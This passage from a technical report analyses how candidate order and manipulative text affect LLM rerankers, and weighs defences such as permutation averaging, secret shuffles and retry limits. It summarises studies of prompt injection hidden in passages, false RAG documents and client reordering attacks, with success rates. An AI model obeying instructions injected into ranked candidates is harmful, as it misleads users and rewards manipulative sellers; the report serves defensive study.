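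A platform that assembles the list itself usually sees every result, so it could run the whole attack unnoticed. Testing the model alone can't rule this out. An outside auditor also needs a record of the orders the platform sent to the model and any results the platform discarded.

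## How position changes the strength of manipulative text

A seller who can influence both the position and the wording of its listing has two ways to raise its rank. In Zhang and colleagues' film test, the effects of a good position and a crude edit roughly added up. Results with stronger text vary much more. Position can nearly double the effect of a sales claim or make no difference, depending largely on how close the choice would have been without it.

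### Adding up or reinforcing

Whether text and position seem to reinforce each other depends partly on the measure. Take a choice between two products, and write t for the pull of the target's text and s for the pull of its slot. Suppose the chance that the model chooses the target is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t + s)))

The two pulls simply add here. With s = 1 in the good slot and s = −1 in the bad one, the formula gives:

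| Pull of the text | Chosen in the bad slot | Chosen in the good slot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (t = 0) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Moderate (t = 2) | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Strong (t = 4) | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The slot adds the same amount to the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), in every row, but it barely raises the probability P when the text already wins almost every time. A fair test of reinforcement therefore compares log-odds, where t and s add directly. Another option is to raise the target's price until the choice is close.

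### What the first slot adds to a sales claim

In their October 2026 audit, Buecheler and colleagues also measured the price-equivalents of added sentences separately for each slot. These are GPT-4o's results for headphones, as a share of the price:

| Added sentence | Worth in the first slot | Worth in the second slot | Worth with slots balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by audio experts | 25.7% | 13.1% | 19.8% |
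| Top seller, over 100,000 customers | 22.8% | 20.4% | 21.4% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 16.2% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 7.1% | 0 or less | 1.3% |
| Neutral fact about a serial number | 7.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

On headphones costing $129.99, the endorsement is worth about $33 in the first slot and $17 in the second. The strongest popularity claim is worth almost the same in both. The claim about 1,000 customers helps only in the first slot, where a note about a serial number helps just as much, so the effect may have little to do with persuasion.

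The endorsement's large gap may have a cause other than reinforcement. In the simple choice model, a sentence with pull δ is worth (δ + s)/λ in the first slot and (δ − s)/λ in the second, where the rival has the better place. Here s is the pull of the first slot and λ is the model's sensitivity to price. The gap is therefore 2s/λ. The first slot alone was worth s/λ, or 1.0%, so if λ never changed, every gap would be about two percentage points.

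But λ does change: each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of a choice by about 1.1 with no added sentence, and by only about 0.3 with the 10,000-customer claim. At the lower slope, the same slot pull gives a gap of 2 × 1.1/0.3, or 7.3 points. This is close to the 6.1 in the table, so a stronger slot pull isn't needed to explain that claim's gap. The endorsement's gap of 12.6 points would fit a slope of about 0.17, which is plausible, since Buecheler and colleagues measured about 0.1 for another type of sentence.

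This distinction matters for understanding the model, but it matters less for judging a seller's motive, because the endorsement lets the seller raise the price by more in the first slot whatever the mechanism.

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the endorsement, or with either best-seller claim, every time, whether it was listed first or second. Position mattered only when a higher price made the choice close. The test used only six product pairs, so small differences between sentences mean little.

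Other models behave differently. For Jev, the strongest popularity claim was worth more than 26% in the first slot but only 4.2% in the second, while the endorsement was worth little in either. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the first slot so strongly that, at equal prices and with the slots balanced, the strongest claim won only 57% of choices, compared with 50% if the model had ignored it. Strong text and strong position bias can each leave the other with little effect.

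### Promotional text inside a document

A sentence's position within a candidate matters too. In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) inserted a promotional sentence into documents that already ranked well. Some sentences were generic advertising; a language model tailored others to the document's topic. The sentences usually lowered a document's rank, so the advertiser aimed to lose as few places as possible. The table shows the average number of places lost.

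| Ranker | Generic, at the start | Generic, at the end | Tailored, at the start | Tailored, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| ColBERT | 9.6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Contriever | 12.3 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| BM25 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The first three are neural rankers older than today's language-model rerankers. BM25 is a word-counting formula, so where a sentence appears in a document can't affect the document's score.

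Moving a generic advertisement from the start to the end reduced the loss in rank by six to eight places with the neural rankers. Parry and colleagues suggest that some of the credit for a relevant passage spreads to the text after it. They also argue that tailoring the advertisement helps more when it is well placed. Measured in places, this holds only for ColBERT, where tailoring reduced the loss by almost nothing at the start and by 1.3 places at the end. With the other two neural rankers, tailoring saved more places at the start, although it removed a larger share of the loss at the end.

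All four rankers score documents one at a time. This rules out attacks that reorder the candidates, but an author can still hide an advertisement where it lowers the document's score least.

Filters can have a similar weakness. Parry and colleagues trained a classifier to detect promotion and tested it on sentences placed just after the most relevant part of a document. Given whole documents, it caught 14% of the generic advertisements and 23% of those tailored by GPT-3.5. Given the same documents in short overlapping sections, it caught 96% and 49%. Operators who scan candidates for manipulative text should scan them in sections too.

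### Injected instructions at the start or end

Prompt injection is a more direct attack, in which a candidate's text includes instructions to the model. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds on rankers. One tries to give the model a different task instead of ranking, and the other tries to redefine relevance. They concluded that the attack worked wherever the instructions appeared in the passage.

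Their evidence for this was thin. They tested placement at the start with only one kind of instruction, on four models, in pairwise and listwise ranking. Seven of the eight success rates were within six percentage points of those for placement at the end. The exception was Qwen3-32B in pairwise ranking, where the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time when placed at the end and 58.8% when placed at the start.

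In their February 2026 replication, Yin and colleagues found almost the same gap for that model and tested placement much more widely. They counted an attack as successful if the altered passage became the model's top choice. The effect of placement depended on the ranking format:

| Format | General pattern | An exception, with instructions that redefine relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Little difference for most models | Qwen3-32B: 95% from the end, 58% from the start |
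| Setwise | End often stronger, by 10 to 20 points | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 84% from the end, 96% from the start |
| Listwise | End moderately stronger in many cases | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 70% from the end, 78% from the start |

Yin and colleagues suggest that injected instructions face less competition when the prompt contains only two passages. This explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't test it by varying the amount of surrounding text separately.

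Placement had a clearer effect on the quality of whole rankings. The researchers added instructions to every irrelevant document in sets of 100, then reranked them with the setwise method. When the instructions replaced the task, Llama-3.1-8B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.695 to 0.517 with the instructions at the start and to 0.162 with them at the end. The first-stage ranking scored 0.506, so reranking kept only a small gain in the first case and fell far below the original ranking in the second. Across both kinds of instruction, placement at the end did more harm for 14 of the 15 models.

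An attacker rarely controls every irrelevant document, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, so these losses are larger than most operators should expect. The replication still refutes the general claim that placement doesn't matter. Many attacks from the start also succeeded, so the end isn't the only dangerous place.

Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model that reads the prompt in both directions before answering, largely resisted both kinds of instruction. In the pairwise and setwise tests, attacks succeeded about 3% of the time on each of its two sizes, compared with averages of 70% and 56% for Qwen3 models of roughly similar size. Flan-T5 also ranked well, and its nDCG@10 hardly changed under attack. But it couldn't produce valid listwise rankings, so the attacks' zero success rate in that format isn't evidence of safety.

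Flan-T5's two-way reading may explain its resistance, but its training was also different. Resistance to injected instructions doesn't imply resistance to persuasive text. The monoT5 ranker in Parry and colleagues' experiment comes from the same family of encoder-decoder models as Flan-T5, and the placement of ordinary advertising strongly affected it.

### Injected text and the candidate's place in the list

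Some injected text works almost regardless of where the candidate appears. Yin and colleagues showed pairs of passages in both orders and shuffled the sets of four. With GPT-4.1 mini, instructions injected at the end of a passage succeeded at least 96% of the time in both formats, so candidate order could have had very little effect.

In the 2024 study of conversational search by Pfrommer and colleagues, the models favoured earlier pages, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also relied heavily on the product's name. GPT-4 Turbo made little use of the page's text. The balance between position, name and text varied between product categories.

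The researchers then added injected text to the page of the lowest-ranked product in each category, with the pages in random order. On average, this closed 83% of the product's gap to first place with GPT-4 Turbo, 96% with Llama 3 70B and 76% with Mixtral 8x22, which had the strongest position effect. A model that normally makes little use of page text can still follow instructions hidden in it. These figures are averages over many page orders, so they don't show whether the injected text worked better when its page came early.

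In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (August 2026) directly tested whether position changes the strength of manipulative text, though in question answering rather than ranking. They wrote false passages that named the correct answer, rejected it and argued for a wrong one, then tried each in all five positions among four genuine passages. Depending on position, the false passages succeeded 93% to 95% of the time with Mistral-7B and 89% to 93% with Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 questions per position, differences this small could easily be chance.

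The structure of the passage mattered more than its position. Moving the rejection of the correct answer to the last sentence lowered the average success rate across four models by 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The rejection therefore worked better early in the passage, whereas injected instructions in setwise ranking usually work better late.

Success rates near 90% also leave little room to detect a benefit from a better position. On the same dataset, the attack succeeded only 44% of the time with GPT-5.5, but Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't vary the passage's position for that model. Position could matter more there because the success rate is much closer to 50%.

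*Can It Reach the Generator?* gives evidence that a document's position can change how strongly manipulative text affects an answer. It studied systems in which one model reranks documents and another uses them to write an answer. The answering model received the same ten documents with or without reranking, so only their order differed. Reranking moved the attacked document up and raised attack success by 16.5% on average. In such a system, the manipulative text first raises its document's rank and then influences the answer from that higher position.

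Passing on only the top five documents reduced attack success by 4.6%. It had almost no effect on an attack that reliably reached the top five, but it reduced the success of another by 17.0%, because the reranker often placed that attack's document between sixth and tenth. A shorter list mainly removes the manipulative text that ranks lowest.

The effect of manipulative text also depends on the other documents in the prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) found that misleading documents made answers to health questions substantially less accurate, but that models could stay accurate when helpful documents were also present. A test that surrounds an attack with weak candidates may therefore overstate the attack's strength.

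The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that position matters when the content leaves the outcome in doubt. This fits GPT-4o's choices at equal prices and the small effect of position in DenialRAG. It doesn't explain every result, such as why putting the text at the end of a passage helps with one model and hurts with another.

### Which tests should vary both

A combined test needs four conditions, with ordinary and manipulative text each in a favoured and an unfavoured slot. The tester shuffles the other candidates and calculates

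reinforcement = (slot effect with manipulative text) − (slot effect with ordinary text)

where each slot effect is a difference in log-odds. A value clearly above zero means that the slot gives manipulative text an extra advantage. If the target wins every time or never, the log-odds are undefined, and the tester needs weaker text or closer rivals.

Marketplaces need this test most, because the same seller may write a description and pay for its place. Setwise and listwise rankers that read text from outsiders also need injection tests with the instructions at both the start and the end of a passage, repeated with the passage in several input positions. If another model uses the ranking, testers should also measure the final answer. But when an attack succeeds almost every time under random orders, testing more positions adds little, and blocking the manipulative text is a better use of effort.

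Shuffling doesn't stop a text attack, because the text moves with the candidate. It removes most of the value of weak claims that depend on a good slot, but leaves most of the value of strong ones. The last column of the table of sales claims shows what a seller could expect if GPT-4o saw the two products in random order. The endorsement would be worth 19.8% instead of the 25.7% it gets in a guaranteed first slot, and the strongest popularity claim would be worth 21.4% instead of 22.8%. The claim about 1,000 customers would fall from 7.1% to 1.3%.

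## Averaging over several orders

A single random shuffle gives every candidate the same chance of a good position, but in any one ranking some still benefit from a lucky position. An operator can reduce this effect by having the model rank the same candidates in several random orders and combining the results. This method, called permutation averaging, needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with a commercial API, but each extra order requires another model call.

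### Permutation self-consistency

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a form of averaging that they named permutation self-consistency. It has four steps:

1. Shuffle the candidates at random and leave the instruction unchanged.
2. Have the model rank them.
3. Repeat with fresh shuffles until there are m rankings.
4. Return the ranking with the smallest total distance to those m rankings.

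The distance between two rankings is the number of candidate pairs that they put in opposite orders, which is the D in the formula for Kendall's tau. Suppose five runs on candidates A, B and C give ABC, ABC, BCA, BAC and CAB. Three candidates have only six possible rankings, so we can check them all:

| Possible answer | Distance to the two ABC runs | To BCA | To BAC | To CAB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
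| ABC | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BAC | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| BCA | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| ACB | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| CAB | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| CBA | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The method returns ABC. A list of 25 candidates has too many possible rankings to check one by one, but Tang and colleagues found that standard algorithms took less than 0.05 seconds of processor time for lists of practical size.

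An older and simpler way to combine rankings is the Borda count, which gives each candidate points for its place in every run. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, A gets 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, B gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6, and C gets 3. A and B therefore tie, although A finished above B in three of the five runs. B catches up because it beat C in four runs and A did so in only three.

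A weak candidate can therefore affect a contest between two stronger ones. A client that chooses which candidates go on the list could try to help B by adding candidates that B beats more reliably than A does. In ordinary use the difference between the methods is small. In the 2023 experiments, the closest ranking consistently beat Borda, but only by about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale.

### What the convergence proof assumes

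Tang and colleagues prove that the closest ranking approaches the true ranking as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes that every run gets some randomly chosen group of candidates into the right relative order and arranges the rest at random. Each pair is then more likely to come out right than wrong. If n is the number of candidates and a pair comes out wrong with probability at most ½ − δ, then

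chance that the result contains any error ≤ n² · exp(−2mδ²)

This bound is small for very large m but uninformative for 20 runs. With 25 candidates and each pair ordered correctly 60% of the time, it takes about 470 runs to bring the bound below 5%. If each pair is ordered correctly 80% of the time, it takes 53. The bound is loose, so real results should be better.

A bigger problem is that a model's mistakes aren't random, so averaging reinforces whichever candidate it ranks higher in most orders, right or wrong. Suppose a model ranks the better of two candidates higher in only 45% of orders. The majority of five runs will then be right about 41% of the time, and the majority of 21 runs about 32%. If the model is right in 60% of orders, those figures become 68% and 83%.

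Frohmann and colleagues put the same idea in terms of scores. A candidate's score under input order π is

score(π) = μ + r(π)

where μ is its average score over all orders and r(π) is the part due to this particular order. Averaging shrinks r and leaves μ alone. If a seller's text fools the model in most orders, that error is in μ, and extra runs only make the seller's place more secure.

### What averaging has gained

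The best-known gains are dated because they come from 2023 models. Tang and colleagues averaged 20 runs in each test. When GPT-4 reranked 20 passages from a good retriever, averaging raised nDCG@10 from 0.732 to 0.769 on one standard test set and from 0.720 to 0.785 on another. GPT-3.5 gained much less on passages from a keyword search, where its scores rose from 0.610 to 0.615 and from 0.576 to 0.596. RankVicuna, a reranker already trained on shuffled lists, scored slightly lower with averaging when it reranked the better retriever's results. Averaging helped in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test set.

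Raising the model's temperature didn't help, so repeating one order with more randomness is no substitute for changing the order.

Averaging also improved rankings in more recent experiments with open models. In the film experiment by Zhang and colleagues, averaging over 20 orders raised nDCG@10 from 0.829 to 0.848. Frohmann and colleagues averaged ten runs of Qwen3-4B, which had not been trained for the task, across 18 document collections. Its nDCG@10 rose from 0.370 to 0.465, and the overlap between the sets of documents above a fixed threshold rose from 0.439 to 0.707.

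Much of the instability remained after averaging. Two single runs ordered 29.8% of candidate pairs differently, and two separate ten-run averages still ordered 18.0% differently. This is probably because a small amount of leftover noise can swap two candidates whose average scores are almost the same.

Averaging can also make results worse. *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems* (2023) found that averaging scored below the mean accuracy of single runs on three of four datasets. On books, accuracy was 0.265 with averaging, compared with a mean of 0.292 for single runs. An operator should check quality as well as stability before paying for the extra runs.

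### Other ways to use more than one order

Cyclic rotation can replace the random shuffles. It puts every candidate in every position once, but a full set takes 25 runs for a list of 25. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rotated and random orders gave very similar results in their test of tool choice.

In repeated selection, the model picks the best candidate from the list, then the best of those remaining, and so on until none are left. Calibration by position measures how a candidate's position affects the model's choices and then corrects for this effect.

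In an August 2026 study, Bito and colleagues compared these last two methods with Borda averaging over three shuffles, using lists of 25 candidates. The table shows their results averaged over three open models. Hit rate is the share of lists with at least one relevant item in the top five.

| Method | Passes per list | Hit rate, films | Tau, films | Hit rate, books | Tau, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
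| No correction | 1 | 52.3% | 0.61 | 23.3% | 0.65 |
| Borda averaging | 3 | 52.4% | 0.74 | 23.9% | 0.76 |
| Repeated selection | 25 | 52.8% | 0.80 | 23.0% | 0.82 |
| Calibration by position | Up to 10, after a costly setup | 56.5% | 0.10 | 24.6% | 0.12 |

The first row also applies to a service that shuffles each list once, because the researchers measured every method over random input orders. A single shuffle needs no extra model calls and stops whoever arranged the list from controlling the order the model sees, but the ranking stays as unstable as before.

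Three passes of Borda averaging, which takes a few lines of code, made the rankings clearly more stable and hardly changed the hit rate.

### Repeated selection

Repeated selection gave the most stable rankings. This may be because the candidates are reshuffled before each round, so one that misses out because of an unlucky position can be picked in the next round and drops one place instead of ten.

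Because the list shrinks with each pass, the 25 passes contain 325 candidate texts in total, the same number as 13 full lists. The delay is harder to avoid because each pass has to wait for the one before it. If a pass takes half a second, 25 of them take 12.5 seconds. Averaged runs can go in parallel, and Tang and colleagues needed at most 25% more time for 20 parallel runs than for one. An operator that only needs the top five can stop after five picks.

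The earlier *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) tested ways to save calls by having Llama 3.3 70B rank 20 films, picking one, three or five at a time. This takes 20, seven or four calls, and the average tau between rankings from reshuffled lists was 0.75, 0.72 and 0.67 respectively. Borda averaging over three runs also reached 0.72. Picking one item at a time raised nDCG@5 from 0.50 to 0.58 for films but lowered it from 0.60 to 0.53 for lists of 20 books.

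Despite the high tau, the method has a security weakness. First place is still decided by a single pass over the full list, so a client that wants its product ranked first and can try repeatedly has the same chance on each try as it would against a ranker that shuffles once. This weakness barely affects tau, which gives first place no more weight than 24th.

### Why the calibrated method is accurate but unstable

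The calibrated method in the table is adapted from *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems*. It starts with up to 150 test lists for which the operator knows the relevant candidate. The operator puts that candidate in each of the 25 positions five times, with the other candidates shuffled, and records which position the model's top choice came from. With one relevant candidate per list, this takes up to 18,750 passes, and a model update could make the results out of date.

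The result is a table of probabilities. Here is an invented one for a list of three:

| Position of the relevant candidate | Model picks position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

This model strongly prefers position 1, so a win from there is weak evidence. If all three candidates were equally likely beforehand to be the relevant one, Bayes' rule gives the winner a probability of 0.80/(0.80 + 0.50 + 0.50), or 44%. A win from position 3 is much stronger evidence and gives the winner a probability of 0.40/(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.40), or 80%. The method shuffles the list, updates every candidate's probability in this way, and repeats up to ten times. It then ranks the candidates by their probabilities at the point when those were most decisive. If the updates have added almost no information, it returns the model's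 original ranking.

This procedure can explain both the best hit rate and the worst consistency. The method keeps only the winner's position from each pass and discards the model's ranking of the other 24 candidates. Ten passes can move a few good candidates towards the top, which is all the hit rate measures, but they can't sort the rest. A candidate that never wins gets a probability that depends on which positions it occupied, so a new set of shuffles rearranges most of the list.

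Membership of the top five must also have changed often. If the same five candidates always made the top five and everything else was random, tau would average about 0.33, because 100 of the 300 pairs would never change order. The measured values were between 0.06 and 0.13. The hit rate can still be high, because a list is a success if any relevant item gets in. Choosing the most decisive moment probably adds to the instability by favouring lucky streaks.

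Bito and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their results also apply only to their adaptation, which had to produce a full ranking. In the original study, calibration beat averaging on all four datasets, with an accuracy of 0.324 against 0.265 on the books dataset.

Another kind of calibration takes less compute and corrects the model's scores for preferences that don't depend on content. When Frohmann and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, nDCG@10 rose from 0.370 to 0.372 and the overlap between retained sets fell slightly.

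### What averaging does to an attacker

In their July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues list a promo@5 of about zero for averaging over 20 runs. They inferred this figure from how averaged scores behave and didn't rerun the attack. The analysis below is also inferred, not measured.

If the service shuffles every list itself, using random numbers the client can't see or predict, the order the client submits has no effect on the result. For this to hold, the service has to assign new labels after shuffling, and it can't use the submitted order to break ties or to place candidates the model left out.

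If the service shuffles the list once per request, the client can still resend the list, get a new random order each time, and keep the best result. Fifty requests would still promote about 12% of the film targets, as in the July study, but the service would generate the random orders instead of the client.

Averaging over several orders makes the result of each try less variable. If a target's output rank varies between orders with a standard deviation of 1.5 places, the average of m independent runs has a standard deviation of 1.5/√m places. The table shows how many places the best of many tries would gain, assuming for simplicity that the variation is normally distributed and that the final rank is the average of the sampled ranks.

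| Runs averaged per request | Best of 50 requests | Best of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 places | 4.9 places |
| 5 | 1.5 places | 2.2 places |
| 10 | 1.1 places | 1.5 places |
| 20 | 0.8 places | 1.1 places |
| 50 | 0.5 places | 0.7 places |

When rankings are averaged over 20 runs, an attacker with 50 tries can promote only targets that normally rank less than about one place below the cut-off. This makes the inferred near-zero rate believable for films, but a persistent client can still gain something. The table's estimates are also optimistic for closely matched candidates. Averaging ten runs cut disagreements in the Qwen3-4B test by only 40%, when it should have cut them by about two thirds if noise had the same effect on every pair. Book rankings depend much more on order than film rankings, so they would need more runs.

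### Rotations leave the client some control

Rotations that start from the submitted order are weaker than secret shuffles. A full set of rotations puts every candidate in every position, so the client gains nothing by putting its product first. But the client still decides which candidate follows which, and Yuan and Yuan proved that rotations can't cancel the effects of that choice. With 25 candidates, the client has about 6 × 10²³ circular arrangements to try. Rotations also aren't random, so a client that finds a good arrangement may be able to reuse it. If the service saves money by running only some of the rotations, the client also regains some control over position.

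The service can fix this by secretly shuffling the candidates once, then rotating the list between runs. With 25 candidates and five runs, it would move the list along by five places before each new run, so that every candidate spends one run in each fifth of the list. When the bias mainly favours a region of the list, this should reduce the effect of lucky placement more than five independent shuffles would, but the effect of neighbours will remain.

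### Giving each candidate set one fixed shuffle

A client gains from retrying only if the result can change. The service can prevent changes caused by shuffling by sorting the candidates by a permanent identifier, combining the sorted list with the query and a secret key, and using the combination to seed the random number generator. The same query and candidates then get the same shuffles whatever order the client sends them in. The model's output can still vary, so the service can also save its first answer and return it whenever the request is repeated.

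The key has to be secret. Otherwise the client could work out the shuffles in advance and choose lists that suit its product.

A fixed shuffle limits retries but doesn't make the ranking more correct because, as Frohmann and colleagues point out, it only selects one of the many order-dependent results. A candidate disadvantaged by the shuffle would stay disadvantaged, so fixed shuffles are best combined with averaging. Changing the key from time to time spreads good and bad positions among the candidates, but each change gives an attacker one new try.

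The client can also get a new draw by changing the request slightly, such as by rewording the query or replacing one weak candidate. A replacement can change the result even without new shuffles. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced one document out of 100 and kept the serving order the same, the top ten of an untrained Qwen3-4B ranker changed for 74.6% of queries. They compared only the documents that appeared in both lists, so the new document's own position doesn't account for the change. An operator that limits retries should therefore count near-identical requests from the same client together.

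### Long lists need a full shuffle

When a list is too long for one prompt, Tang and colleagues apply their method separately within each sliding window. The starting order can still affect the ranking, because it determines which window a candidate begins in and how many windows it must advance through.

They ran GPT-4 from the retriever's order and from its reverse. With 20 passages in one prompt, the averaged nDCG@10 was 0.649 from the retriever's order and 0.656 from the reverse, so the starting order made little difference. With 100 passages in windows, the scores were 0.757 and 0.696. An attacker who controls the order of a long list can still influence the ranking, however many times the service shuffles passages inside the windows.

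A service that doesn't trust the submitted order has to shuffle the whole list before dividing it into windows, and reshuffle it for every run. If it has its own relevance scores, it can arrange the windows by those instead.

### Doesn't the retriever's order contain useful information?

The original order of the candidates often carries useful information about their relevance, and shuffling discards it. *Decision Models as Rerankers* measured this loss for Perplexity Decider v1.3 on 35 test sets. With all candidates in one multiple-choice question, shuffling them once lowered the model's nDCG@10 from 0.538 to 0.520, averaged over six families of tests.

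The loss was 0.034 on BEIR, a varied group of search tests with up to 100 candidates per query. It was 0.007 on lists of 20 text passages, which could be due to chance, and 0.006 on BRIGHT, a set of difficult queries for which the first search works poorly. Some models lose little or nothing. The score of Google's Gemini Decision 1 changed by less than 0.005 on each of the three test sets whose candidates the study shuffled.

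Other designs lose less when candidates are shuffled. *Can System-1-Style Decision Models Replace Dedicated Rerankers in RAG?* (2026) found that the decision model PPLX scored 0.013 higher with candidates in the retriever's order than in shuffled orders. The gap fell to 0.006 with a two-stage procedure in which the model ranks two groups of ten, keeps five from each, and chooses the final five from those ten.

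These drawbacks come mostly from shuffling just once, and averaging several shuffles can more than make up for them. GPT-4's score of 0.649 on 20 passages came from random orders, while a single run in the retriever's own order scored 0.609.

Still, an operator with a good retriever shouldn't have to give up what it knows. The better approach is to pass that knowledge on as a number. The service shuffles the candidates, averages the model's scores, and then adds the retriever's score with a weight w:

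final score = w × retriever score + (1 − w) × averaged model score

The retriever and model scores first need to be on the same scale, such as 0 to 1. Suppose hotel A has a retriever score of 0.9 and a model score of 0.60, while hotel B has 0.5 and 0.66. If the retriever's weight, w, is 0.1, B ranks higher, with 0.644 to A's 0.630. If w is 0.2, A ranks higher, with 0.660 to B's 0.628. The operator can choose w by testing several values on queries with known relevant results.

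The studies above don't test this formula as a defence, but with it the operator knows exactly how much the retriever's score counts, which isn't the case when that information is left in the input order. The operator can also set w to zero for a list from an untrusted client. The score must come from the operator's own retriever, not the client. A seller who rises in the retriever's ranking still gains something, but w limits how much.

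The operator can also write each candidate's retriever score beside it in the prompt. The score then moves with the candidate when the service shuffles the list, but the operator can no longer tell how much weight the model gives it.

The same idea applies to ties. *Decision Models as Rerankers* found that GPT-6 Luna gave 100 candidates only four or five different scores. Breaking its ties at random instead of by the retriever's order lowered nDCG@10 from 0.315 to 0.293 on one test set. Operators can avoid this loss without using the submitted order by breaking ties with their own retriever's scores.

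A compromise is to combine one run in the retriever's order with one in a shuffled order. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested this on lists of 100, where the second run doubled the comparisons from 50 to 100. This compromise is reasonable if the operator controls the first search. If a client supplies the list, half of the evidence still comes from an order the client chose.

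### How many runs to use

For quality alone, five to ten runs are usually enough. Tang and colleagues found that five runs gave 67% of the improvement from 20, with sharply diminishing returns after five to ten. Security may require more, depending on how often a client can retry. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the number of runs needed is

m ≥ (c × s / g)²

where s is the standard deviation of a target's output rank over random orders, g is the largest gain the operator will accept, and c depends on the number of tries. It is about 1.16 for five tries and 2.25 for 50.

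With s = 1.5 places and a largest acceptable gain of one place, 50 tries require 12 runs and five tries require four. If s is three places, as it might be for sparse product data, 50 tries require 46 runs. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of runs needed, so for an unstable ranker, limiting retries takes much less computation than adding runs.

An operator can then choose the number in four steps:

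1. Take a few hundred real lists and run each in 20 random orders to estimate s.
2. Calculate m from the formula for the number of retries that the service allows.
3. Average m fresh runs per list and check that ranking quality is at least as good as with one run.
4. Attack the averaged ranker with the allowed number of retries, and raise m if too many targets get through.

Step 4 is necessary because the formula rests on a simple model of the noise.

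### Stopping early

Many lists are easy to rank, so the service can save money by stopping once the result is settled. If it needs only a winner, it can plan nine runs and count how often each candidate comes first. It can stop when the leader is ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of runs left, because the remaining runs can't change the winner. With two serious contenders, this takes about five runs on average if one candidate wins 95% of the time, and 7.5 if they are evenly matched.

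More aggressive stopping rules save more runs but make the result depend more on luck. Suppose a target reaches the top five in 30% of orders. If it needs a majority of nine runs, it gets in about 10% of the time. If the service stops whenever the first two runs agree, the figure rises to 14%, because two lucky runs are now enough. An attacker who can retry will find those cases, so any stopping rule needs to be in place during the attack test.

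It also makes sense to spend extra runs on close cases. Most of the candidates an attacker can promote are just below the cut-off, so a service can identify close cases by the gap between the last candidate inside the top k and the first one outside it. It could run every list five times, then run the 20% of lists with the smallest gaps another 15 times, for an average of eight runs per list.

Overall disagreement between two runs is a poor signal for choosing which lists to run again. Du tested it on two models and two datasets, giving four more runs to the 10%, 25% or 50% of lists with the most disagreement. In seven of the 12 cases, a simpler policy did at least as well on cost and both measures of the result, and better on at least one of the three. Those policies included choosing lists at random and judging closeness from a single run. Disagreement helped predict how far averaging would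 move a ranking, but not whether the move would improve it.

The gap at the cut-off may work better, but it too is an estimate from a few noisy runs. The operator should check it on new orders and compare it with simply giving every list eight runs.

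## Making the ranker ignore order

Averaging takes more compute because the model has to rank each list several times. A ranker that ignored input order would need only one run. Operators can try to build one by changing the prompt, the training or the way the model processes the list.

### Asking the model to ignore order

The easiest option is to add a sentence to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested five wordings on their film reranker. One described the candidates as an unordered set, one told the model not to favour earlier or later items, and one gave it the role of a "position-invariant" reranker. The other two asked it to reason step by step and to follow a list of rules.

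The reordering attack promoted 36 of 300 targets into the top five with the original prompt, which didn't mention order, and between 36 and 39 with the new wordings (a promo@5 of 12.0% to 13.0%). The range of the position curve also hardly changed.

This reranker was a hard test of whether instructions work, because it had been trained on one fixed wording and generates no text. A program reads each candidate's score from the model's probabilities, so telling the model to reason step by step produces no reasoning. The shopping agents tested by Allouah and colleagues are a fairer test, since they are general-purpose models that explain their choices. The table uses the fitted coefficients to estimate how often each agent would choose the position it picks most, in a text list of eight identical products. Without position bias, each position would be chosen 12.5% of the time.

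| Model | Favourite place | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 30.2% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 21.9% | 18.2% |

Claude's share for first place went up because the instruction mostly reduced its preference for the places just below. On the shop page, it lowered Claude's top-row coefficient from 1.250 to 1.039, but at that level a top-row position still nearly triples a product's odds.

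Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the model's mechanism rather than a misunderstanding of the task. This makes sense, because an instruction only adds text to the prompt and leaves causal attention and position encoding unchanged. A newer model might follow the instruction better, but an operator shouldn't count the instruction as a defence without testing it.

### Correcting the output probabilities

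An operator who can read the model's output probabilities has another option that needs no training. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) proposes running the ranker on empty passages. Any preference it then shows must come from position, because the passages have no content. The method uses that preference to correct the probabilities for real lists, and the paper reports consistently better rankings from a single pass.

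A correction based on an empty list can remove only a position preference that stays the same whatever the candidates contain. If one hotel does better near the front and another near the back, the empty list reveals neither effect. Frohmann and colleagues tested a similar correction, which barely changed ranking quality and slightly reduced stability. Better rankings alone therefore don't show that the correction protects against reordering.

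### Training on shuffled lists

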